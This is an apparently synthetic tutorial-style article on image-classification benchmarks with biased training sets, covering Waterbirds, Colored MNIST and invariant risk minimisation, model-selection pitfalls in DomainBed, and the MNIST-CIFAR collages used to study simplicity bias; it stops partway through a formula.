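# Image-classification benchmarks with biased training sets: Colored MNIST, MNIST–CIFAR collages, ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and what they measure

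## How a biased training set tests what a classifier has learned

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A benchmark, which is a dataset with a scoring rule, measures how well the classifier does on pictures it has not seen. Some benchmarks put an easy hint in the training pictures, such as a colour or background that goes with each class, and break the link between hint and class at test time. Researchers use the change in accuracy to infer whether the classifier learned to use the object, the hint, or both.

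A classifier trained to tell ducks from swallows in photographs can predict the label from the bird's shape or from the background, because photographers mostly capture ducks on water and swallows against the sky. The label should depend on shape, the *core feature*. The background is a *spurious cue*, because it predicts the label in the training data but should not determine it. A collection of such photographs is a *biased training set*, whether a researcher arranged the bias or it came from photographers' habits. Its *correlation strength* is the share of images in which the cue agrees with the label. A duck flying overhead is a *conflicting example*, because its shape points to one label and the sky behind it to the other.

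The benchmark designer decides which property of an image should still predict the label when circumstances change. Nothing in the pictures themselves marks the background as spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, notes that someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would count the background as relevant and the bird's own features as spurious. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes the distinction by splitting each input x into a core part, whose distribution for a given label is the same in training and at test, and a spurious part, whose distribution for that label differs.

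Ordinary training takes no account of that decision. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the standard procedure, looks for the model parameters θ that make the average error on the n training images as small as possible:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction for image xᵢ is from the label yᵢ. The formula includes the images and their labels, but not the reason for each label. As Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, ERM will therefore learn any pattern that predicts the training labels.

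### Tying the cue to the label and breaking the tie

Researchers usually test a trained classifier on held-out pictures from the same distribution as the training set. If the ducks sit on water in both sets, a classifier that recognizes water can score as well as one that recognizes birds.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in a toy problem. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. At least three rules fit the training images, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Only a test that varies position separately from shape could show which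 rule the network had learned.

In each of these benchmarks, the designer picks a core feature and a cue, builds a training set in which the cue predicts the label, and then tests on an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) set, here meaning one in which that link no longer holds. In a *randomised test set*, the cue varies independently of the label, so half of the ducks have sky behind them and half have water. In a *reversed test set*, the cue matches the wrong label in all or most images, so ducks appear in the sky and swallows over water. A reversed set can push accuracy below chance. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports below-chance accuracy for ERM after training with an extreme spurious correlation and testing with the correlation flipped.

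Ordinary photographs sometimes break the link. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) reports that recognition algorithms recognize cows on Alpine pastures but miss or misclassify cows on a beach. But a beach photograph differs from a pasture photograph in its light as well as its background, and perhaps in the size and pose of the cow. A constructed benchmark is useful because its designer knows what changed.

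Even a well-built cue will not mislead every classifier. Geirhos and his co-authors note that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because its design treats all positions in an image alike. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, make the same point about a model with greyscale input, which cannot use a link between colour and label. They argue that a benchmark's behaviour should depend on how often cue and label go together, which is a property of the dataset alone, and on how easily the model can learn the cue and how hard the intended target is to learn, which also depend on the model.

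### Partial and complete correlation

Under *partial correlation*, the training set still contains some conflicting examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known case, Waterbirds, which pastes photographs of birds onto land or water scenes. The background agrees with the label in 95% of its 4,795 training images. A classifier that used only the background would misclassify the other 240, and ERM counts those errors. Under *complete correlation*, the strength is 100%, so the training set contains no conflicting examples.

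Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, compared the two conditions on the same dataset. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on all of Waterbirds and then on Waterbirds without the 240 conflicting images, which make up about a twentieth of the training data. Accuracy on the network's worst combination of bird and background fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, and overall test accuracy fell from 93.6% to 68.4%.

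With complete correlation the training data cannot say which feature the designer meant. The name for this condition is *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, write the set of such predictors as

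F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

where F contains every function the model could represent, L(f) is the expected loss of f on the training distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. If every duck is on water and every swallow in the sky, a perfect shape classifier and a perfect background classifier both belong to F^ε. A million more ducks on water would leave both of them there. A single conflicting example could remove one, and Lee and colleagues use cows on grass and camels on sand to make the point: the label of one cow in the desert decides between the animal rule and the background rule.

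If the cue and the label agree in every training example, the outcome depends on the learner's own biases. One of these is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones, which is clearly visible in tests on collages of handwritten digits and photographs. A network trained under complete correlation may sort ducks from swallows by water and sky, but it has made no mistake that the training labels could have corrected. The cue is still spurious, because that depends on the intended task, however strong the correlation. But a low score then reflects the learner's preference among rules that fit the training set equally well, rather than a failure to use the evidence in it.

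D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the cue improves predictions on the training distribution. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, possibly using information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate classifier for that dataset would have to use the ink. In the bird example, shape alone determines the label, so a classifier can ignore the background without losing training accuracy.

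### Training a new model or probing an existing one

Many studies show altered pictures to an existing model instead of training one on a biased set. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models this way, and *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 vision-language models. Vision-language models learn from captioned images. They can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a jeep car" and picking the closest match.

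Training a new model shows what a known correlation does under a given training method, and the researcher can vary the correlation's strength. Probing a finished model shows what it has learned to depend on from data that the researcher did not control and often cannot inspect. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of model on the same images. The two designs overlap, since the "new" models trained on Waterbirds are usually networks that have already trained on other photographs and start with features learned from them.

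Low scores from probing can have more than one cause. Roder and Schweighofer report that CLIP, an early vision-language model, classifies 60.0% of the Waterbirds test images correctly, but only 31.5% in its worst combination of bird and background. They did not train it on Waterbirds, so the 95% correlation in that training set cannot be the cause. CLIP may have learned a similar correlation from the web. But 60% is poor for a choice between two classes, and the categories "waterbird" and "landbird" may have contributed as much to the errors as the scenery.

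### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides failures on rare combinations. Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, which gives four groups:

| Group | Background agrees with label? | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | Yes | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | No | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | No | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | Yes | 1,057 | 22.0% |

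*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. To compute it, one scores each group separately and takes the minimum. If the test images came in the proportions of the table, a classifier could get every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right and still average 98.8%. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero. The actual result for ERM in Sagawa and colleagues was less extreme but of the same kind, with an average of 97.3% and a worst group of 60.0%. (Their average weights the groups by their share of the training set, whereas Roder and Schweighofer count every test image equally, so the averages from the two papers are not comparable.)

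The number of groups grows with the number of cues. UrbanCars, a benchmark of composed images, has eight groups because it combines two types of car with two backgrounds and two kinds of accompanying object. Sarridis and colleagues found two models with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes (83.1% and 83.0%), but very different worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars (86.4% and 31.2%, respectively).

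### Why one score is ambiguous

A little arithmetic shows how far a single number can mislead. Suppose a two-class classifier follows the cue on a share q of the images. On the rest it judges the object, and gets it right with probability a. Its accuracy is then

- q + (1−q)a when the cue always agrees with the label,
- q/2 + (1−q)a when the cue is random, because following it works half the time,
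- (1−q)a when the cue always points the wrong way.

With q = 0.6 and a = 0.9 this gives 96%, 66% and 36%. The table sets that classifier beside two others, all invented for illustration:

| Classifier | Cue agrees | Cue randomised | Cue reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Often follows the cue (q = 0.6, a = 0.9) | 96% | 66% | 36% |
| Ignores the cue, weak on objects (q = 0, a = 0.66) | 66% | 66% | 66% |
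| Follows the cue even more, perfect on objects (q = 0.68, a = 1) | 100% | 66% | 32% |

All three classifiers score 66% on the randomised set, so a researcher could not tell them apart from this OOD score alone. One never uses the background but often misidentifies the birds. Another is always right when it judges by the bird rather than the background.

A classifier can have low worst-group accuracy without using the background. For example, one that answers "landbird" to every picture has a worst-group accuracy of zero because it gets every waterbird wrong.

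It helps to add a *matched control*, a second test set with the same objects and editing in which the cue still agrees with the label. Subtracting the randomised score from the score on this set leaves q/2, because the object accuracy a cancels out. The difference is 30 points for the first classifier, so its q is 0.6. It is zero for both the weak classifier and the one that always answers "landbird".

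Both sets of test images need the same editing because cutting out a bird and pasting it elsewhere can make the bird itself harder to recognise. Suppose pasting lowers a from 0.9 to 0.8 in the first classifier. The classifier now scores 62% on pasted birds with random backgrounds, 34 points below its 96% on the original photographs, but four of those points come from the pasting. It scores 92% on pasted birds with agreeing backgrounds, so the difference between the two pasted sets is 30 points again. ImageNet-9, from Xiao and colleagues, makes this comparison in its *background gap*, which is the accuracy with a random background of the right class minus the accuracy with a background of a random class.

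Bersch and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own results. They pasted objects onto backgrounds of steadily less related classes, and accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 points between the most and least related pairings. They exclude the gap between original photographs and composites from that figure because scaling and inserting the objects may account for some of it. On a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings, accuracy *rose* as object and background grew less related. The arithmetic above is too simple to account for this, since no value of q produces such a rise.

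Natural photographs seldom come with a matched control. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses a statistical substitute called *effective robustness*. The paper fits a curve to models without special robustness training, predicting accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the shifted set exceeds that prediction. This avoids mistaking a generally better classifier for a more robust one, but it doesn't identify which cue was responsible.

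How much an edit damages an image can determine which feature a model appears to rely on. An earlier study found that convolutional networks lose more accuracy when an edit disrupts shape than when it removes texture, which suggested that they rely mainly on shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each edit blurred the boundaries between categories, then compared shape and texture edits that did equal damage by this measure. All five convolutional networks retained less accuracy when texture was removed, which suggests that they rely more on texture. The damage estimate uses hand-designed image measurements, which may miss losses that affect a network. The new study also replaced the earlier one's shuffled image patches with a smooth distortion, so matching the damage may not fully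 explain the reversal.

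## Colored MNIST: colour against digit shape

Colored MNIST tests whether a classifier relies on a handwritten digit's colour or its shape. Its designers chose every probability in it, so readers can calculate what a colour-based or a shape-based classifier should score and compare a trained network with those figures. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) made it from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of digits, to test the training method they proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

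### Building the dataset

The images fall into two training *environments* and one test environment. An environment is a set of data from one set of conditions, and here the conditions differ only in how colour relates to the label. Every image goes through the same steps:

1. Digits from 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the preliminary label 1.
2. A random draw flips that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one that counts in training and scoring.
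3. A second draw sets a colour code. The code copies the final label, but flips with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Code 1 makes the digit red and code 0 makes it green.

Colour therefore depends on the label after the flip, not on the digit. A 3 that ends up with label 1 will probably be red in training. The test set is reversed, so red usually goes with label 0 there. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the construction, gives 30,000 images for each training environment and 10,000 for the test environment.

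The expected accuracies follow directly from the rates:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Both pooled | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour only (red means 1) | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (5 or above means 1) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Even a perfect reader of digits gets a quarter of the images wrong, because a quarter of the labels are wrong on purpose.

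### Why the label noise favours colour

Without the flips in step 2, shape would predict every training label and colour only 85% of them, so minimising training error would favour shape. The flips lower the maximum accuracy from shape to 75% but leave colour at 85%, because colour is assigned using the label after the flip. Colour therefore carries information about the flip that the digit's shape does not.

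It might seem that a classifier could do better still by combining the two. Out of every 100 pooled training images, the numbers on average are:

| | Shape gives the right label | Shape gives the wrong label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colour gives the right label | 63.75 | 21.25 |
| Colour gives the wrong label | 11.25 | 3.75 |

In the pooled training environments, colour and shape indicate different labels in 32.5% of images. Such conflicts are far more common than in Waterbirds, but they do not help a classifier learn to rely on shape, because the label matches colour in about two thirds of them. The best prediction is therefore always the label that colour indicates, and no classifier can expect more than 85% accuracy on new images from these environments.

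An ideal learner with unlimited data would also rely on colour here, so ERM's reliance on it is not a quirk of neural networks. In the terms of D'Amour and colleagues, this is a structural failure rather than underspecification. The original Colored MNIST is therefore poor evidence of simplicity bias. Colour is probably easier to learn than shape, but it is also the better predictor, and a low test score doesn't show which of these led the model to use it.

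*Understanding Domain Generalization* argues that mislabelling a quarter of the data is less unrealistic than it may seem, because an image can lack some of the information that decides its label, which has the same effect as noise. It adds that analyses of ERM's failures commonly assume a core feature that only partly predicts the label. The argument seems fair for some tasks. Arjovsky and his co-authors mention X-ray images labelled with biopsy results, and no reader of X-rays could predict every biopsy. It is less convincing for tasks like recognising birds, where shape usually determines the label.

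### Invariant risk minimisation

The training data reveal that colour is the wrong feature only when they are split by environment. About 80% of red digits have label 1 in one training environment and about 90% in the other, whereas 75% of digits 5 to 9 have label 1 in both. Colored MNIST was meant to test *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a method for finding features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments.

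The method divides the model into a part Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w on top of it. With R^e for the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σₑ R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

The condition requires a single w to be the best possible classifier in each environment separately. If Φ encodes colour, the best classifier weights colour at odds of 4 to 1 in the first environment and 9 to 1 in the second, so no single w is best in both. If Φ encodes only shape, the odds are 3 to 1 in both environments, and the same w is best in both.

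This is hard to optimise, because every condition contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Φ produces the prediction, and w is a dummy number that multiplies it. The gradient measures how the loss in environment e would change if all predictions became slightly more or less confident. A colour classifier fitted to the pooled data is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so it incurs a penalty. The number λ sets the weight of that penalty against ordinary accuracy.

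The penalty is zero for a network that outputs zero for every image, because its gradient is also zero, so only the accuracy term discourages that solution. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the experiment, reports this as the most common failure. When λ is too high, the network returns the same value for all images and its accuracy stays at 50%. The reproduction came close to the original figures, but only after many settings and tricks, and training was still unstable for some random seeds.

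### The original scores and the greyscale control

The original experiment used small fully connected networks. The accuracies are means over ten runs, with standard deviations:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best possible without colour (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |
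| Random guessing (theoretical) | 50% | 50% |

ERM performs almost like a classifier that uses only colour. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is slightly above the 85% that colour alone would give, which suggests that the network also memorised some training images. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it did not classify every image by colour.

The greyscale model is the control. It uses the same training as ERM, but on images without colour, and it scores about the same in training and at test. This shows that the network can learn the digit shapes despite the wrong labels, and that the test digits are no harder than the training digits. ERM's collapse therefore comes from the remaining difference, colour, which lowers its test score by about 56 points.

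The control also gives a realistic standard for judging IRM. IRM's 66.9% is best compared with the 73.0% that the same kind of network reaches on images without colour, rather than with 100%. By that standard, IRM recovers roughly nine tenths of the accuracy lost to colour. However, anyone who knows that colour is the problem can remove it, which is much simpler than using IRM and gives a better result. The case for IRM therefore depends on situations where the spurious cue is unknown or cannot be removed.

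It is doubtful that this success carries over to such situations. The original paper's theoretical guarantee covers only linear models and requires more environments as the model gets larger. The paper has no proof for the nonlinear case, so the result with two environments and a neural network is empirical. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) repeated the experiment with the roles swapped, so that colour kept a constant relation to the label and the digit did not, which made IRMv1's failures easier to see. It also shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the stable feature even in very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ERM. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues) reports that IRM's performance can drop sharply when the spurious correlation is strong.

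*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on a coloured MNIST with two colours per label, using two ways of dividing the training data into environments. IRM did no better than ERM in either, while a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. If each label had two colours of its own, as the description suggests, then colour identified the label in every training environment. A rule based on colour would have been perfectly stable, so IRM could not reject it. IRM can only discard a cue whose strength varies between training environments. Such variation may still not be enough. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that most methods fail on Colored MNIST because the invariance they achieve holds only in the training environments.

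### Who picks the model

Every training method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or, for IRM, the penalty weight λ. Researchers usually train many versions and keep the one that does best on validation images set aside from the training data. On Colored MNIST, this procedure favours the wrong model because colour predicts the label as well in the validation images as in the training images. A colour classifier gets 85% on the validation images, while a perfect shape classifier gets 75%.

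Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. Their test suite, DomainBed, compares methods that learn from several environments and face a new one at test. They ran nine methods on seven datasets, tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices. They then picked the best of the 20 models in three different ways. One of these was *oracle selection*, which means choosing among trained models by their accuracy on labelled data from the test distribution. On the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, the choice decided the result:

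| How the researchers picked the model | ERM | IRM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on validation images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Accuracy on a training environment left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Oracle selection | 30.0% | 65.2% |

Leaving out a whole training environment does not help, because a colour rule from one environment still gets 80% or 90% in the other.

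IRM's advantage disappears with ordinary validation. The search covered λ from 0.1 to 100,000, and at the low end IRM is nearly the same as ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark in the 2021 version of the study that most of their fourteen methods behave like ERM under some settings. Validation on colour-biased images will tend to pick those settings. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem within single training runs, where checkpoints with high validation accuracy often do badly at test.

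The oracle row is some evidence that the IRM penalty produces shape-based models that ordinary training rarely finds, since the best ERM model reached only 30% with the same number of tries and the same access to the test distribution. But recognising those models requires labelled images with reversed colours, and anyone who has such images could simply train on them. The DomainBed paper limits this access to one query per setting, at the end of training, and still rejects oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark.

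In this table, IRM leads ERM by 35 points when both use oracle selection and has no lead when neither does. Comparing an oracle-selected IRM with an ordinarily selected ERM would give a gap of 55 points, 20 of which come from the selection alone. A paper that reports a gain on Colored MNIST without its selection rule therefore omits something that can affect the result more than the method does. The hyperparameter search also varies. For example, *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) searched over five penalty weights between 1,000 and 100,000 for IRMv1, and also over the length of training, which DomainBed keeps fixed.

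Oracle selection can even favour a bad rule. A classifier that predicts the opposite of what colour indicates scores 15% in training and 90% at test, well above the 75% that a perfect digit reader would score. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) guards against this by counting a run as satisfactory only if it beats chance and scores higher in training than at test. It explains that the reverse pattern usually means the model has learned a degenerate rule such as "not color". On the original dataset, a test score clearly above 75% is therefore suspicious.

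DomainBed's headline score for Colored MNIST averages three experiments, each with a different test environment. When the reversed environment is in the training data, the correlations between colour and label nearly cancel out and ERM learns the digits, scoring 72.7% and 73.2%. Its average of 52.0% under ordinary validation therefore combines two near-perfect results with one complete failure. Colored MNIST also has a large influence on IRM's overall standing. With oracle selection, IRM beats ERM by an average of 11.7 points on Colored MNIST but trails it by 1.8 points on the other six datasets. Across all seven, no method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule.

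Results from 2026 are similar to the oracle row. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, report an average accuracy of 33.0% for ERM and 65.1% for IRM, with worst-group accuracies of 25.1% and 64.6%. Their method trains a second network to recognise the colour and penalises the classifier for relying on the same parts of the image. Its best variants reach 69.7% on average and 67.6% in the worst group, below the original greyscale model's 73.0%. Since colour and shape occupy the same pen strokes here, part of the gain may come from the sampling rather than the penalty. The method draws all combinations of label and colour equally often, which already breaks the link between them.

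Their selection rule keeps the model with the highest mean of average and worst-group accuracy. On images with the training colours, this rule would select a shape classifier over a colour classifier. A colour classifier averages 85% but gets 0% on every group with the "wrong" colour, for a mean of 42.5%, while a perfect shape classifier gets 75% on both measures. Such a rule needs a record of each image's colour but no reversed images. The paper describes the rule as meant for validation time but defines both accuracies on test data, so it is unclear how much the rule differs from oracle selection.

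### Other datasets with the same name

Many papers use the name Colored MNIST, or CMNIST, for datasets with different rules. Some changes are mild, as in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), which keeps the 25% label noise and the reversed colours but labels digits as even or odd. Other versions remove the label noise, give each of five or ten classes its own colour, and include only a few training examples whose colour conflicts with their class.

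These last changes turn the test into a different one. Take a version with ten classes, no label noise, 1% conflicting examples in training and random colours at test:

| | Original, training | Original, test | Ten classes, training | Ten classes, test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour only | 85% | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

In the ten-class version, shape predicts the training labels better than colour, though only by one percentage point, so simplicity bias is a natural explanation if a network relies on colour. In the original, colour is the better predictor, and a network that relies on it is using the stronger signal in its training data. Scores on the two versions also can't be compared directly. A test accuracy of 10% is chance level with ten classes, but with two classes it shows that the network is systematically wrong. An accuracy of 75% is a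 perfect result on the original but a middling one on the ten-class version.

Two papers from 2026 show how the shared name can mislead. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues) lists 78.5% worst-group accuracy and 90.6% average accuracy for Group DRO on "CMNIST", figures taken from earlier work. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Medina and colleagues report 63.8% and 66.1% for the same method on a dataset of the same name. On the original Colored MNIST, no classifier can exceed 75% in every combination of label and colour, so the first pair of figures must come from a different dataset. The gap of almost 15 points in worst-group accuracy is therefore not evidence that either team trained Group DRO better.

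Methods may also use different information, even when the images are identical. IRM requires the environment each training image came from, and Group DRO requires the image's colour. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses Colored MNIST in a setting where the method also receives unlabelled images from the test environment. Those images show which combinations of digit and colour are common at test, which is information that neither ERM nor IRM has.

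## MNIST digits joined to CIFAR photographs

Testing whether networks rely on a feature because it is easy to learn requires an easy feature and a hard one that predict the label about equally well. The original Colored MNIST does not meet this condition, because colour is both easier to learn and a better predictor than the digit's shape. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark that does in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. The upper half of each image is a handwritten MNIST digit, and the lower half is a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every image in one class shows a 0 above a car, and every image in the other shows a 1 above a truck.

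The training set has 50,000 images and the test set 10,000, each 64 pixels high and 32 wide. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training photographs per class, so each photograph of a car or truck must appear about five times, presumably with different digits. Many later papers call the dataset Dominoes, and some put the digit at the bottom.

The digit and the vehicle are perfectly correlated and there is no label noise, so the task is underspecified. The original paper treats both halves as legitimate predictors, while later studies treat the vehicle as the core feature and the digit as the spurious cue.

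### A definition of simplicity

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the decision boundary it requires, meaning the border between the inputs a classifier puts in one class and those it puts in the other. A feature is simpler the fewer linear pieces a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. They apply this definition to synthetic data, in which each feature is a single number from one of these "blocks":

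- In a *linear* block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. One cut at zero separates them.
- In a *k-slab* block, positive and negative examples alternate over k separate intervals. With three slabs the negatives are in the middle and the positives on both sides, so a classifier needs two cuts. With k slabs it needs k − 1.
- In a *noisy linear* block, a share p of the examples falls between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of label. A classifier can only guess there, so its best accuracy is 1 − p/2.

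A typical synthetic dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. A model with *simplicity bias* would use the linear feature and neglect the slab features.

The definition applies to the collages only by analogy, because the paper does not count the linear pieces needed to separate cars from trucks. The digit is almost certainly simpler than the photograph, since a single flat boundary in pixel space separates handwritten 0s from 1s nearly perfectly. But the definition does not establish how much simpler the digit is, and it would be hard to apply to two features of ordinary photographs, such as texture and outline.

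### Randomising one half at a time

To find out which half a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replace one half of each test image with the same half of another image drawn at random. Write an image as x = (x_S, x_R), where S is the part to randomise and R is the rest. Draw a labelled image (x_S, x_R, y) from the data distribution, and independently draw a replacement x′_S from the distribution of that part over all images. The *S-randomised accuracy* of a classifier f is

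acc_S(f) = P[ f(x′_S, x_R) = y ].

The replacement looks like any other digit or photograph but carries no information about y. If S is the digit, the result is a randomised test set with the vehicle as the core feature.

The *S-randomised AUC* uses the same altered images but looks at the network's raw scores instead of its final answers. One moves the threshold for answering "truck" from high to low, and at each setting computes precision (the share of "truck" answers that are right) and recall (the share of trucks found). The AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is 1 if every truck scores higher than every car, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the label and the classes are equally large. (In other papers "AUC" usually refers to a different curve.)

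A network relies exclusively on the digit if randomising the digit brings accuracy and AUC down to 0.5, and it is *invariant* to the photograph if randomising the photograph changes nothing. For accuracy alone, the two tests overlap a good deal. After either replacement, the halves still agree in half of the images by chance. Let a be the accuracy on those images, and d the share of the conflicting images on which the network follows the digit. Then

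- randomising the photograph gives an accuracy of (a + d)/2,
- randomising the digit gives an accuracy of (a + 1 − d)/2.

With a = 1, a network that always follows the digit scores 100% and 50%, and one that follows it in 80% of conflicts scores 90% and 60%. The two scores always add up to 150%, so either one is enough to calculate d.

The AUC can show that a network uses the photograph when accuracy does not. Suppose a network's score is twice the digit's value plus the photograph's value, where each value is +1 or −1. The digit always determines the predicted class, so the accuracies are again 100% and 50%, the same as if the network ignored the photograph. But with random digits, trucks still tend to score higher than cars, and the digit-randomised AUC is roughly 0.8. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore stronger evidence than 50% accuracy that the network ignores the photograph.

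### Exclusive reliance on the digit

In the paper, four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) all reached 100% accuracy on ordinary test images. Their AUC stayed at 1.00 with random photographs but fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 with random digits. The networks gave nearly the same score to a 1 above a car as to a 1 above a truck. The results were the same with the digits 1 and 4 in place of 0 and 1, or with aeroplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

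As a control, GoogLeNet was trained on the photographs alone and reached 95.4% accuracy. It can therefore learn to tell cars from trucks, but did not do so when a digit was available. The digit was a slightly better predictor in practice, and once a network had learned to use it, the photograph could not raise its accuracy further. However, a network that used both halves would be harder to fool by altering one of them. Shah and colleagues computed a single small perturbation that misleads DenseNet121 on images in general, and 99.3% of its size fell on the digit's pixels.

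The synthetic data are stronger evidence for simplicity bias, because their features really are equally predictive. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the simplest feature, even when the data had one linear feature and 249 slab features. Without the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

One experiment combined a simple but noisy linear feature, which allows at most 95% accuracy, with seven-slab features that allow 100%. Fully connected networks of six sizes, each using the best of 180 combinations of training settings, scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data and still used only the noisy feature. Unlike on Colored MNIST, a learner that maximized accuracy would avoid the simple feature here. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that networks can rely on a feature because it is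 simple, even when doing so lowers their accuracy, though the data were artificial numbers, not images.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several separately trained models, which helps if they make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles only on synthetic data. When all features were equally simple five-slab blocks, different networks happened to learn different ones. Single networks scored about 75% on a deliberately small training set, and ensembles of five and ten scored roughly 15 and 20 points higher. When a noisy linear feature was present, every network learned it and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten scored 75%, no better than one network. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues later used collages of four blocks to test a method that forces the models to differ.

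*Adversarial training* trains a network on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to mislead it. On the collages, it raised accuracy under such attacks from about zero to between 98.1% and 99.1%, without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. It did not make the networks use the photograph. When the digit was randomised, accuracy stayed near 50% with or without adversarial training. The paper's heading for this column of results refers to randomised photographs, but this must be a mistake, because its text and other results agree that accuracy falls to 50% only when the digit is random.

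The attack also favored reliance on the digit over the photograph. It could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That limit is common for MNIST but about ten times the common limit for CIFAR-10. A black-and-white digit stays readable after such a change, but a small photograph may not. The result shows that adversarial training does not automatically make a network rely on all the available features, though a weaker attack might have had a different effect.

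### Why gradient descent favours the linear feature

Shah and colleagues also prove that a small network shows the bias on an artificial dataset. Each example consists of d numbers and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The first number equals y. The second is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones, which makes it a three-slab feature. The rest are noise. The network has one layer of k hidden units:

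f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

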